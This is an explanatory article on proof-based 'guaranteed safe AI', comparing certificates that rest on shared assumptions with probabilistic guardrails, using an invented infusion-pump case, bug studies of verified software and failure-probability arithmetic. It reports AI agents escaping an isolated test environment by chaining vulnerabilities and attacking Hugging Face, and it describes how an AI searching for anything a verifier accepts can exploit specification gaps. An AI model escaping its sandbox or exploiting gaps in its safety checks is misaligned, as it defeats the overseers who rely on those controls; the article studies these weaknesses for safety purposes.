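# How proof-based safety assurance concentrates residual risk in shared assumptions

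## What a safety proof says and what it takes for granted

Guaranteed safe AI is a family of proposals for letting an AI system take an action only if a program has checked a mathematical proof that covers it. The idea comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science in which engineers prove that software or hardware has a stated property instead of testing it on many inputs.

A safety proof is always about a written description of how the world responds to the system's actions and which results are acceptable. It shows that the results are acceptable if the description is right, but it does not show that the description is right.

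Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues named and defined this family of approaches in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024). They argue against relying on tests alone because testers can miss failures. They note that ChatGPT went through several months of detailed evaluation, yet users got round its safety precautions within a day of its release.

### The three components

The framework has three parts. The world model is a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect the world. The safety specification is a formal statement of which effects are acceptable. The verifier is a program that accepts or rejects a proof that an action, or a whole system, meets the specification in the world model. An accepted proof is called a certificate.

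The proof includes a world model because most of what people mean by safety concerns outcomes. Without one, as Dalrymple and colleagues point out, a proof can only relate a system's inputs to its outputs. For instance, an engineer could prove that a pump controller never orders more than 40 milligrams of a drug an hour, but proving that this dose won't poison the patient requires a model of the patient's body.

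The formal definition of a guaranteed safe AI system shows how the proof depends on the world model. A policy π maps the history of observations and actions to a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m maps a state and an action to a set of probability distributions over what comes next. A specification ψ gives each pair of policy and world model a value between 0 and 1, and a verifier V computes or estimates that value. A guaranteed safe AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that V(π, m) falls within a permitted range. The tuple does not include the actual world. A separate clause requires m to cover every future effect that bears on the specification, with a conservative margin where feasible, but V takes m as given, so people have to establish by other means that m is good enough.

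"Guarantee" has a broader meaning here than the word suggests. A co-author of the framework, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, separates three strengths of it:

- a yes-or-no proof, for example that two subsystems never run at the same time;
- a proved bound on a probability, for example that a subsystem has at most a 1% chance of exceeding 15°C while it operates;
- a proof that an estimate will converge on a correct bound given enough computation, which leaves open how far off the estimate is today.

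The world model and the specification can also each be a set or a probability distribution, so the guarantee can cover several theories of the world or several readings of "harm". This definition is broad enough that Dalrymple and colleagues count Yoshua Bengio's work on probability estimators among the central examples of guaranteed safe AI, so both proofs and estimators fall within it. The contrast between them is sharpest when the proof is yes-or-no, because a proof that only bounds the risk at 1% leaves up to 1% risk on each action even when every assumption holds.

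Dalrymple launched the Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British research agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page in late 2026, the £59m programme is building open-source tools for machine-checked proof and has shifted its applications towards cybersecurity, where it funds eight projects with £22m.

### An invented example: infusion pumps

The following case and its figures are invented. A hospital chain lets an AI system set the pumps that deliver one intravenous drug. The system reads a patient's record and proposes a rate in milligrams per hour, and the pump accepts the rate only if it comes with a certificate.

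The world model treats the body as a single well-mixed tank of V litres. The pump adds R milligrams an hour. The body clears k litres of blood an hour, so at a concentration of C milligrams per litre it removes k × C milligrams an hour. The concentration then changes at the rate

dC/dt = (R − kC) / V

and settles, if nothing else changes, at R/k. To this equation the chain's pharmacologists have added one rule about people: every adult clears at least 4 litres an hour. The specification is a cap on the blood concentration of 10 milligrams per litre, and in this example injury begins as soon as a patient passes the cap.

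The proof assumes that a patient starts below the cap and receives 40 milligrams an hour or less. To pass the cap, the concentration would have to be still rising when it reached 10. But at 10 the body removes at least 4 × 10 = 40 milligrams an hour, which is at least as much as the pump supplies, so the concentration cannot rise further. The AI system writes this argument in a formal language for each patient, and a proof checker, the verifier in this case, confirms every step.

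The clearance rule is deliberately loose. Most adults in the example clear more than 4 litres an hour, and the proof does not depend on how much more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes this as a sound overapproximation, meaning a model that leaves a quantity vague but contains only true statements about it. Such a model can support a guarantee without describing the patient fully, but the guarantee does not hold for a patient outside the model's limits.

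The trusted base is everything that must be right for a certificate to mean what it should, but that the proof does not establish. For the pumps, the record has to belong to the patient in the bed and give the right starting concentration. The pump has to deliver the rate on its display. The tank equation and the clearance rule have to hold, and 10 milligrams per litre has to be a harmless level. The proof checker has to reject invalid proofs, and its axioms have to be sound. In *Safeguarded AI*, the ARIA programme's thesis of May 2026, Ammann writes that any theorem in the programme's planned proof database is true "modulo the proof checker and its axioms".

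Some of these items concern only one patient. If a nurse mistypes a starting concentration, only that patient's certificate rests on a false assumption. Every certificate the chain issues depends on the clearance rule, the cap and the proof checker. When many certificates depend on the same member of the trusted base, that member is a shared assumption.

Residual risk is the probability of harm that remains after assurance work. If everything in the trusted base is true, a certified rate has zero probability of taking a patient past the cap, however many doses are given. The entire residual risk of overdose is therefore the probability that something in the trusted base is false and that harm results.

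### Void guarantees and unsafe actions

Doctors in the chain now begin to prescribe a second drug that halves the rate at which the body clears the first. The world model does not include this interaction. Three patients have a normal clearance of 5 litres an hour, and each receives the first drug at a certified rate.

| Patient | Takes the second drug? | Pump rate (mg/h) | Clearance now (l/h) | Concentration settles at (mg/l) | Certificate | Dose |
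|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | 30 | 5 | 6 | void | safe |
| B | yes | 20 | 2.5 | 8 | void | safe |
| C | yes | 35 | 2.5 | 14 | void | unsafe |

All three certificates rely on the rule that every adult clears at least 4 litres an hour, and that rule is now false. A guarantee is void when its proof relies on a false assumption, and an action is unsafe when it causes harm. The second drug voids every certificate in the chain, including those of patients who never take it, but it makes only some of the doses unsafe.

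Nothing about Patient A has changed. A's clearance is still above 4 litres an hour, and a proof that assumed only this about A would still hold. A's certificate is void because the system proved it from a statement about all adults. The number of certificates that one false assumption can void therefore depends partly on how broadly the assumption is worded. Patient B is outside the model's limits, and only the low pump rate keeps B under the cap. Patient C's drug level had settled at 7 milligrams per litre before the second drug. With a tank of 25 litres, C's level passes the cap between five and six hours after clearance halves.

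The certificates do not distinguish C from the other two. If the hospital ran the proof checker again, the checker would accept all three, because every step still follows from the premises. If the hospital learned that the clearance rule was false, it would know that it could not rely on any of its certificates, but it would have to check the prescription records and the pump rates to find out who was in danger.

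The chance that the rule is false is therefore separate from the share of doses that do harm if it is false. A chain could lose every guarantee it has and still injure almost nobody if very few of its patients take both drugs at a high rate. The same mistake would do much more harm in a chain that routinely prescribes the two together.

### An estimator in place of a proof

The alternative is to estimate how likely each proposed action is to cause harm, and to block the action if that probability is too high. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes such a guardrail as one use of a "Scientist AI", a system that would explain the world and answer questions about it without pursuing goals of its own. The Scientist AI is a research plan with two main parts, a world model and an inference machine. The world model would generate many competing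 theories of the data and weight each one by how well it fits and how short it is. The inference machine would then average over those theories to answer questions with probabilities.

As a guardrail for a second AI, the Scientist AI would first list the plausible interpretations of a safety rule such as "do no harm". It would then estimate the probability that a proposed action violates at least one of them, and reject the action if the estimate is above a threshold. In simulations reported in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024), one such guardrail prevented every death of the simulated agent when the threshold was low, but let the agent die frequently when it was high.

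In the hospital, the estimator would take Patient C's record and the proposed dose of 35 milligrams an hour and return a probability of harm. It has no rule that every adult clears at least 4 litres. If some of its theories include an interaction between the two drugs, they raise the estimate for Patient C in proportion to their weight, which may or may not be enough to stop the dose. Those theories don't change the estimate for Patient A, who takes only the first drug.

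The estimator cannot reduce the risk to zero. An exact calculation over all the theories is generally infeasible, so Bengio and colleagues plan to approximate it with a neural network, whose accuracy should improve as computing power increases. For the near term, they propose a less reliable option, an existing language model fine-tuned to judge risks. Either version will sometimes give a harmful dose a low risk estimate. Each query is processed without memory of earlier ones and is another opportunity for that mistake. But the same network and theories produce every answer, so the mistakes may not be independent.

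The claim at issue is that a safety proof's residual risk lies in the world model, the specification and the verifier, which all certificates share, so one false assumption can void every guarantee at once. Under the same claim, an estimator has a small risk of error on every query, and its total risk grows with the number of queries.

The first half is close to what people who work on such proofs expect. Ammann writes that as AI systems take over more of the search for proofs, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Ammann treats this as a reason to build better auditing tools, because people most need to understand and check the specifications and assumptions. Dalrymple and colleagues argue similarly that every strategy for making AI safe relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes those beliefs explicit.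 They are replying to critics who doubt that anyone can model the world accurately enough. In the hospital, the false belief is a single written line about clearance, which a pharmacologist could have read and questioned before the first patient took both drugs.

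## What a proof removes and where the remaining faults turn up

The clearance rule that failed Patient C would have been false even if nobody had proved anything from it. A doctor who dosed by the same rule could have ordered the same 35 milligrams an hour. Some critics think the proof contributed very little.

### The objection that a proof only moves the problem

In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the Python testing library Hypothesis, separates four levels: the properties that should always hold, the specification of what a system does, the code that implements it, and the physical world. Each level can fail to match the next, and no proof covers the physical world.

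He replies to Dalrymple and colleagues that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Anyone relying on the proof still needs convincing that the world model matches the world closely enough and that the verification is sound. He would rather people spent that time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and arguing directly about why each would or wouldn't happen.

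Hatfield-Dodds's example is a proposal by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro that DNA synthesis machines should formally verify that the DNA they make is safe for humans. He thinks this would require something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since nobody yet knows what all of human DNA does. But the difficulty depends heavily on the property being proved. Engineers could prove, without any biology, that a machine's software never prints a sequence on a given list of pathogens, because that property concerns only strings of letters. Compiling the list would require biology, and whoever did it could make mistakes. This fits his objection quite well, but the proof would still rule out software faults that cause the machine to print a listed virus.

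Hatfield-Dodds wants verification in the portfolio of safety methods and broadly favours using AI to write verified software, but complains that some papers over-claim.

He is right that a proof leaves the world model as uncertain as it was before, but the proof can still reduce the total risk. In the hospital chain, an overdose could happen because the AI system misplaced a decimal point and proposed a rate above 40 milligrams an hour, or because a patient clears the drug more slowly than the rule allows for. The proof prevents every overdose caused by a misplaced decimal point but doesn't address slow clearance. If nine overdoses in ten came from slips in the calculation, the chain would prevent those nine by requiring certificates. The risk of the tenth would then be all that remained, but it would be no larger than before.

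A faulty proof checker can pass a bad rate, and nurses may watch patients less closely because they trust the certificates. Both dangers are new, and in a chain that already had very few slips, they could in principle do more harm than the proofs prevent.

### How one proof covers every run

Slips relative to the model are hard to rule out without a proof, and Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1*, explain why. A program is unsafe if some input makes it do something forbidden after some number of steps. Anyone who finds such an input can demonstrate the fault by running the program. Safety is the opposite statement:

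for every input x and every number of steps s, program P run on x for s steps has not violated the specification.

Logicians call a statement of this form Π1 and the claim that a bad input exists Σ1. A passed test establishes the safety statement for only one input, so a program that has passed any number of tests may still fail on an untested one.

Kang and Kim cite the breach of July 2026, in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had tested and validated the environment, but the agents got out by chaining together several previously unknown vulnerabilities.

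A finite proof can cover infinitely many runs because it doesn't go through them one at a time. The usual method is to find an invariant, a property of the program's state that holds at the start, that no single step can break, and that rules out a violation. Suppose a program simulates the infusion pump by updating the concentration C once a minute:

next C = C + (R − kC) / 60V

As before, R is the pump rate, k is the clearance and V is the volume of the tank. The invariant is that C is at most 10.

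- It holds at the start, because the proof assumes that the patient begins below the cap.
- One update cannot break it. The body clears only a small fraction of the tank in a minute, so the highest next value comes from the highest current value, C = 10. There, as in the earlier proof, the body removes at least as much as the pump adds, so the concentration stays level or falls.
- It rules out a violation, because a violation is a concentration above 10.

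The argument concerns a single update, but it holds whether the infusion lasts an hour or a year, at every permitted rate and every clearance of 4 litres or more. Simulating ten thousand patients would show only what happens to those patients.

Turing's undecidability theorem implies that no single procedure can sort all programs into safe and unsafe ones. An engineer may still be able to prove a particular program safe, but some safe programs have no proof in a given theory, and the search for a proof may never end. Kang and Kim conclude that engineers should build a system so that its safety is proved before deployment, instead of building it first and trying to prove it safe afterwards.

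### Four places where the risk remains

Kang and Kim then suppose that the engineer has succeeded and ask what could still go wrong. To answer, they divide the trusted base into four conditions.

- The verifier has to accept only valid proofs.
- The theory, meaning the axioms and rules that the proof uses, has to be consistent.
- The mathematical definitions have to capture what people mean by safety. For a safety proof, this is the question of whether the specification is right.
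- The "schema", which ties each symbol in the model to something in the deployed system, has to fit that system. This is the question of whether the world model is right.

For a safety proof to be right, the theory it is written in only has to be consistent. Suppose a theory proved a program safe, but the program had a bad input. Running the program on that input is a finite calculation, which the theory can reproduce step by step, so the theory would also prove the program unsafe and would therefore be inconsistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a consistent theory with enough arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency, so people have to trust that it is consistent or prove it in a stronger theory that they also have to trust.

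Even so, Kang and Kim think the exchange is a good one. Without proofs, every new program brings a new statement about infinitely many runs, supported only by tests. With proofs, all the programs rely on the statement that the theory is consistent, which logicians have studied for a century. Kang and Kim write that this replacement is all that verification offers, "and that is a great deal". On this view, sharing an assumption across many proofs is partly an advantage, because the assumption gets far more scrutiny than anyone could give each program.

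They make an exception for the schema, which engineers have to check separately for each deployed system. In July, the tests of OpenAI's environment treated its package registry only as a channel for downloading software, but the registry could also be made to send requests to other servers. A safety proof based on the same assumption would have been valid, and the agents would still have escaped.

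Kang and Kim compare proofs about different systems, each with its own deployment. The hospital chain has one world model for all its patients, so its certificates also share the schema. The fit between model and world therefore counts as a shared assumption when the certificates cover many actions of one system, but not when they cover many separate systems.

### Where testers found the faults

If this account is right, people who attack verified software should find faults in the trusted base and in unproved code, and few or none in what the proof covers. Several researchers have checked whether this happens.

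Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, tested compilers, the programs that translate source code into machine instructions. Their tool, Csmith, generates random C programs with only one correct result each. The team compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. A compiler that disagreed with the majority was probably at fault. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs to 11 development teams, and every compiler they tested silently produced wrong code for some valid input.

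One of the 11 was CompCert, a compiler whose optimising stages come with a machine-checked proof. Csmith found six wrong-code bugs in CompCert's front end, which handles the C source and which the proof did not cover. Two more bugs came from CompCert's formal description of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one type of instruction. The proof was valid, but it assumed that this description was correct. The assembler, the next program in the chain, rejected the oversized numbers, so the mistake did no harm.

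Yang and colleagues found no bugs in CompCert's middle end, where a compiler rearranges code to make it run faster. The result is strong because they had designed Csmith mainly to find middle-end bugs and had found them in every other compiler they tested. They ran tests on CompCert for about six years of processor time. Its main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, partly in response to their reports, and by early 2011 the development version was the only compiler in which Csmith could find no wrong-code errors.

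*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research systems, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of the same data on several servers and has a machine-checked proof that the copies stay consistent in a defined sense. The team read the code and ran the servers while duplicating network packets, interrupting disk writes and injecting errors from the operating system. In more than eight months, they found 16 bugs, most of them in the shim layer, the unproved code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk.

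| Location of the bug | IronFleet | Verdi | Chapar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shim layer | 0 | 8 | 3 | 11 |
| Specification | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Verification tools | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Proved protocols | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Most of the shim bugs came from wrong assumptions about the system's environment. Verdi's developers assumed that the operating system would deliver a client's whole request in one piece, and the server crashed when only part of it arrived. Chapar's algorithms were designed for a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate them. One Verdi crash, however, happened inside code generated from the proved program. A function on one server ran out of memory when another server had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, and the proof did not cover this failure because it did not model memory use.

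IronFleet's verification tools had a more alarming fault. If the prover crashed, the build tool reported that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. The prover in the IronFleet download did crash, because the developers had packaged it with incompatible libraries. In a separate test of IronFleet's specification, Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of the server so that it no longer discarded duplicate requests, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers disagreed that this was a bug, since they had never read the consistency property as including protection against duplicates.

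The five bugs in the specifications and tools wholly or partly voided the servers' guarantees, much as the second drug voided Patient A's certificate, but none made a server crash or give a wrong answer. Fonseca and colleagues explain that proved code can fail at a proved property only if the developer writes a bug and the specification or verifier is wrong in a way that hides it. A mistake in the shim layer can cause a failure on its own.

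This protection is weaker when the author of the code is looking for anything the verifier will accept. An AI system that searches this way may simultaneously find a gap in the specification and a harmful action that the gap allows. Fonseca and colleagues make the related point that the correctness of verification tools matters even more if the programmer is an adversary.

For contrast, they sampled a year of bug reports from four widely used systems without proofs. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They did not compare the total numbers of bugs, because the unverified systems are much larger, have many more features and have far more users to report bugs. But they had looked specifically for protocol bugs in the verified systems and found none.

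The faulty interface code and specifications typically came to only a few hundred lines, a tiny part of the trusted base. Because the faults were concentrated in a small area, the team knew where to look, and the tests it built for those parts detect 13 of the 16 bugs automatically.

In a more recent test, the software was written by AI agents. Ten agents used Lean, a programming language that also checks proofs, to build and verify lean-zip, a version of the zlib compression library. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it returns the original. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Gopinathan (2026) gave the code to a Claude agent after removing the theorems and documentation, so that the agent would not know about the proofs. The agent had fuzzers, which are programs that feed software huge numbers of mutated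 inputs. Sixteen fuzzers made 105,823,818 runs in about 19 hours.

Gopinathan reports no memory faults in lean-zip's proved code, but two faults outside it. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files had no theorems at all, and a 156-byte file with a listed content size of several exabytes crashed it. The other fault was in the Lean runtime, the support code that every compiled Lean program uses. If a program requested a block of memory close to the largest size the machine can represent, the size calculation wrapped round to a small number, so the runtime allocated a tiny block and the program wrote past its end. This fault was in every version of Lean 4 up to that date.

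The clean result is weaker evidence for the theorems than the number of runs suggests. The fuzzers mainly looked for memory errors and crashes, whereas the theorem is about getting the same data back. Lean's design also prevents most memory errors in ordinary Lean code, whether or not anyone proves a theorem about it, so the clean result is partly due to the language.

### What a proof adds when testing was already good

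The compilers in the Csmith study had plenty of bugs for a proof to remove. The standard library of the Rust programming language is a useful example of code with few bugs left to remove. Rust's compiler rules out many memory errors, but about 7,500 functions in the library are marked "unsafe", which means that programmers take over some of the compiler's checks. Developers had tested this code for years, partly with Miri, an interpreter that detects forbidden memory behaviour as a program runs.

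*Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (Cook, Delmas and colleagues, 2026) describes an open campaign, begun in November 2024, to prove that the library's functions are free of such behaviour. The library has 33,955 functions. The team's tool automatically set up 16,748 proof attempts. Each one calls a function with symbolic values that stand for all possible inputs, and a program called a model checker explores every path through the code. Of these attempts, 11,970 succeeded and 4,778 failed because of time limits, unsupported features or missing descriptions of low-level operations.

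The campaign found no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities, but it did find missing "unsafe" labels, wrong safety comments and some incorrect documentation. Its randomised tests also showed that some processor-specific operations gave wrong results. Cook and colleagues take the lack of new vulnerabilities as a sign that the earlier testing was effective. They think the main value of the work is the guarantee for each verified function, since testing covers only the inputs tried.

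A proof that finds nothing wrong can still justify a lower estimate of the risk, because people no longer have to allow for an undiscovered fault of that type in that function. The size of the reduction depends on how likely such a fault was, and in well-tested code it may have been unlikely. The result also covers the easier part of the library. The tool skipped 9,635 functions because they work on many types of data, which it cannot yet handle. It does not check for data races, in which two parts of a program access the same memory at once without coordination. Nobody had completed the two challenges on parallel code. Developers had reported more than 74 soundness bugs in the previous three years, so the library had faults before the campaign, and some of those that remain may be in the parts that are hardest to prove.

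### How far the claim holds

If the verifier works, a proof nearly eliminates the risk of errors relative to the model. In CompCert and the three distributed systems, the proofs covered the type of code in which comparable unverified software had repeated bugs, and testers who searched hard found none in the verified code. The remaining risk is concentrated in the trusted base, and most of it was there before anyone wrote the proof. The claim that a proof moves risk without shrinking it is accurate only for this remaining risk.

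These studies do not show how many faults remain. Donaldson (2026) observes that finding bugs depends as much on how reliable a system already is as on how clever the tests are, so the length of a bug list may reflect how well the code had been tested before. Fonseca and colleagues also left the operating system, the core of the verifier and the hardware out of their study, so the lack of reported bugs there is weak evidence that those parts are sound.

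A count also gives every bug the same weight. Verdi's memory crash happens only when a server has fallen half a million requests behind. The fault in the Lean runtime was in every Lean 4 program, although an attacker could exploit it only where a program let outsiders choose the size of a memory block. The shim layer had 11 of the 16 bugs in the distributed systems, but its share of the risk could be higher or lower. That share depends on how often each fault is triggered in use and how much damage follows, and none of these studies measured either.

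The faults also all came from software, where the world model describes a computer. Even though people design computers and write manuals for them, the description can omit something important, as the Spectre attacks on processors showed. Hatfield-Dodds's objection is therefore strongest for proofs about things people didn't design, such as bodies, pathogens or societies. Bug counts from compilers and servers give little idea of how often a rule about the human liver, such as "every adult clears at least 4 litres an hour", will be false.

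## How the probabilities work out over many actions

Suppose the hospital chain's pharmacologists put the chance that their clearance rule is false at 1%. If the rule is true, it prevents every overdose; if it is false, the chain can expect 100 overdoses in the 100,000 doses it plans to give. A second chain plans to give the same number of doses but relies on an estimator that independently lets through an average of one overdose per 100,000 doses. Both chains therefore expect one overdose on average, but the first has at least a 99% chance of having none, while the second has about a 63% chance of having at least one.

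### One shared assumption or many separate errors

In the shared case, all N actions rely on one assumption, which is false with probability δ. If the assumption is true, no action fails. If it is false, each action fails independently with probability q, the conditional failure rate. Only harm counts as a failure, so Patient A's void certificate does not count as one.

In the independent case, each action fails with probability ε, the per-query error, regardless of whether other actions fail. This is an idealisation, because a real estimator's mistakes may be correlated.

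The invented figures are δ = 0.01, q = 0.001, ε = 0.00001 and N = 100,000. Since δ × q = ε, any single dose is equally risky in both chains.

If the clearance rule is false, the first chain leads to Nq = 100 overdoses on average. The rule has a 1% chance of being false, so the first chain's overall expected number of overdoses is Nδq = 1. The expected number for the second chain is also 1, given by Nε.

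The first chain has an overdose only if the rule is false and at least one dose then does harm. Under a false rule, all N doses are safe with probability (1 − q)^N, so the chance of at least one failure is

δ[1 − (1 − q)^N]

With 100,000 doses, a false rule is practically certain to hurt someone, and the result is 1%. In the second chain every dose is a new opportunity for an overdose, and the chance of at least one is

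1 − (1 − ε)^N

which comes to 63%.

The variance is the average squared distance between the number of overdoses and its mean. In the first chain the number is 0 with a probability of 99%, which is 1 away from the mean. With a probability of 1% it is close to 100, which is 99 away. These give 0.99 × 1² + 0.01 × 99² = 99, and the scatter around 100 adds about 1 more, for a variance of about 100. The general formula is

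δNq(1 − q) + δ(1 − δ)(Nq)²

For the second chain the variance is Nε(1 − ε), or about 1.

A very small correlation between doses produces this difference. In the first chain, two given doses both cause an overdose with probability δq², or 1 in 100 million. Independent doses would do so once in 10 billion. The correlation between any two doses is

ρ = q(1 − δ) / (1 − δq)

or about 0.00099 on a scale where 1 means that they always fail together. But 100,000 doses make about five billion pairs. The variance is Nε(1 − ε)[1 + (N − 1)ρ], and since (N − 1)ρ is 99, the correlation multiplies the variance by 100. An auditor who compared a few thousand doses would have no hope of detecting it.

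| | Shared assumption | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Expected overdoses | 1 | 1 |
| Chance of at least one | 1% | 63% |
| Average number when there are any | 100 | 1.6 |
| Variance | 100 | 1 |
| Correlation between two doses | 0.00099 | 0 |

### Which profile is worse depends on the harm

A chain that cares only about the average number of overdoses has no reason to prefer either profile.

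If the first failure is irreversible, the shared profile is much better. When an AI system's first unsafe action disables its overseers, only the chance of any failure matters, and that chance is 1% with the shared profile and 63% without it. The shared profile can still be better when its assumption is much less reliable. If δ were 10%, the expected number of overdoses would be ten for the first chain and one for the second, but the first chain's chance of having any would still be only 10%.

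The ranking reverses, and the second chain is safer, when the worst outcome is many failures together. Suppose each chain's intensive care units can treat four overdoses but not five. The probability of five or more overdoses is 1% in the first chain and about 0.4% in the second. The probability of ten or more is still 1% in the first chain, but only about 1 in 9 million in the second. If the damage grew with the square of the number of overdoses, the expected damage would be about 101 units in the first chain and 2 in the second.

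People have long disagreed about how to weigh a small chance of a large loss. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, note that some people go by the expected loss and others think large risks deserve extra weight. They do not need to settle the dispute, because on both views a risk is at least as bad as its expected loss. So a 1% chance of 100 overdoses is at least as bad as one certain overdose, and a risk-averse hospital would consider it worse.

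Failures from one cause need not happen at the same moment. Rausand, in *Common Cause Failures*, gives the example of gas detectors in a room where the humidity has risen. Every detector becomes more likely to fail, but a long time may pass between failures. Under a false clearance rule, an overdose would occur about once in every thousand doses. The figure of 100 overdoses therefore assumes that nobody notices the first few and stops the pumps. If a chain changed every pump's rate at midnight, there would be no early overdoses to warn the staff.

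### The number of assumptions matters more than the number of actions

The chance of at least one overdose grows very differently in the two chains:

| Doses | Expected overdoses in each chain | Shared assumption | Independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00001 | 0.001% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 0.001 | 0.095% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.63% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1 | 1% | 9.5% |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1% | 63% |
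| 1,000,000 | 10 | 1% | over 99.99% |

The two profiles barely differ for the first hundred doses. With more doses, a false rule is more likely to cause harm, so the first chain's risk rises until it levels off at δ. The expected number of overdoses keeps rising in both chains. The claim that risk under proof does not grow with the number of actions therefore holds only for the chance of at least one failure, after enough actions, and not for the total harm.

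The limit also depends on a yes-or-no proof. If a proof only bounds each action's chance of failing at ε, then the chance of getting through N actions unharmed can be as low as

(1 − δ)(1 − ε)^N + δ(1 − q)^N

The first part now shrinks with every action, so a certified system can face both kinds of risk. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* (2018) gives the example of a program whose basic operations each fail with a probability of around 1 in 10 million. The paper's method proves a bound on the chance of any failure, and the bound grows in proportion to the amount of data the program processes.

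A safety proof normally relies on several shared assumptions, each with its own δ. Suppes proved in 1966 that the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013), this is the tightest general bound if the premises are consistent and the argument needs every one of them. The sum is exact if no two premises can be false together.

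Kang and Kim locate the remaining risk in four places, and each can be given its own δ. Suppose the hospital puts the chance of a fault at 0.7% for the world model, 0.2% for the specification and 0.1% for the proof checker, with a negligible chance that the underlying mathematics is inconsistent. The chance of at least one fault is then at most 1%, whether the chain gives a hundred doses or a million. Making the proof checker ten times less likely to be faulty would lower this limit only to 0.91%, while halving the chance of a fault in the world model would lower it to 0.65%.

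The sum of the failure probabilities is a valid upper bound on the chance of any failure even if the faults are related, and it is often only slightly more pessimistic than a bound that assumes independence. *Trace Abstraction Modulo Probability* uses a method that allows for correlated failures to show that an unreliable program runs without any failure with a probability of at least 0.9928. An earlier tool that assumed independence gave 0.9949.

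A premise counts for less than its full uncertainty if the proof can do without it. Suppose the hospital could prove a dose safe from either the clearance rule or a daily blood test, and each premise has a 1% chance of being false. The proof fails only if both are false. A refinement of the theorem by the logician Ernest Adams gives each premise half weight, so together they contribute at most 1% instead of 2%. If they were independent, they would contribute only 0.01%, but the theorem must also hold when a single cause, such as a mix-up of patients, makes both false.

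The number of assumptions may itself grow with use. A chain that starts to certify a second drug needs a second clearance rule. Suppose it divides its 100,000 doses equally among several drugs, and each drug has a separate rule that is false with a probability of 1%, independently of the rest:

| Separate rules | Doses under each rule | Chance of any overdose | Expected overdoses under one false rule | Variance of the total |
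|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 1% | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 9.6% | 10 | 11 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 47% | 1 | 2 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 63% | 0.001 | 1 |

In every row, the chain's expected number of overdoses is one. Certificates with different assumptions fail separately, so each false rule does less damage, but it is more likely that some rule is false. With a separate rule for every dose, the first chain has the same risk profile as the second. If one team had written all the rules from the same textbook, the rules would not be independent, and the chain's risk profile would be closer to the top row than it would be with the same number of independent rules.

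Some designers deliberately keep the number of assumptions low. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), which proposes provable limits on what AI agents may do, studies guarantees that apply to every agent under the same deployment conditions. A deployment's assumptions are supported by guarantees supplied with the modules used to build its tools. A new agent then adds no new assumption, but it increases the number of actions that a false assumption can affect. In the paper's example, the assumption is that a service charges no extra fees, which a recorded payment within budget does not prove.

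A value of δ also applies only to a certain period. The clearance rule was true until doctors began to prescribe the second drug. If such a change has a 1% chance of happening each year, the rule has nearly a 10% chance of becoming false within ten years, even if the chain gives few doses. Risk under proof can therefore grow with time, even when it does not grow with the number of actions.

### When something searches for the gap

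The value q = 0.001 applies to doses chosen for ordinary medical reasons, of which only one in a thousand is harmful if the rule is false. An adversary who knows that the rule is false can make every proposal a certified dose that does harm, which brings q close to 1. The chance of any overdose is still 1%, but the expected number rises from 1 to about 1,000, and if the rule is false, there are about 100,000 overdoses. The correlation between doses rises from about 0.001 to nearly 1.

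A system can have the same effect without intending harm. Suppose an AI system draws up many certified options for each action and picks the one that scores best on some goal, such as speed of treatment. Suppose also that when a rule is false, each option has an independent probability q of being harmful, and any harmful option outscores all the safe ones. With m options, the system picks a harmful one with probability 1 − (1 − q)^m. If q is 0.1%, the conditional failure rate rises from 0.1% with one option to 63% with a thousand and over 99% with five thousand. A failure rate measured on prescriptions written by humans would therefore greatly underestimate the rate for an AI system that searches widely.

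Someone who can tamper with the deployment may also be able to make an assumption false, which raises both δ and q. In principle, an adversary can exploit an estimator's blind spots in the same way, so both approaches face this danger.

### Common-cause failure in reliability engineering

Engineers have worked with shared causes of failure since the 1970s, mainly in nuclear power. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) defines common-cause failures as failures of multiple components from shared root causes. One example is the 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant. Zio (2025) warns in a lecture that such failures can defeat several protective barriers at once, and that analysts who leave them out grossly underestimate the risk.

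The most widely used method is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, explain it as a way to divide a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ

The first part covers failures of that component alone, and the second covers failures from a shared cause. β is therefore the fraction of the component's failures that come from a shared cause.

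Take two identical pressure sensors, either of which can shut down a plant. Engineers test them at intervals of τ, and a failed sensor stays failed until the next test. The average probability that neither works when the plant needs them is approximately

[(1 − β)λτ]² / 3 + βλτ / 2

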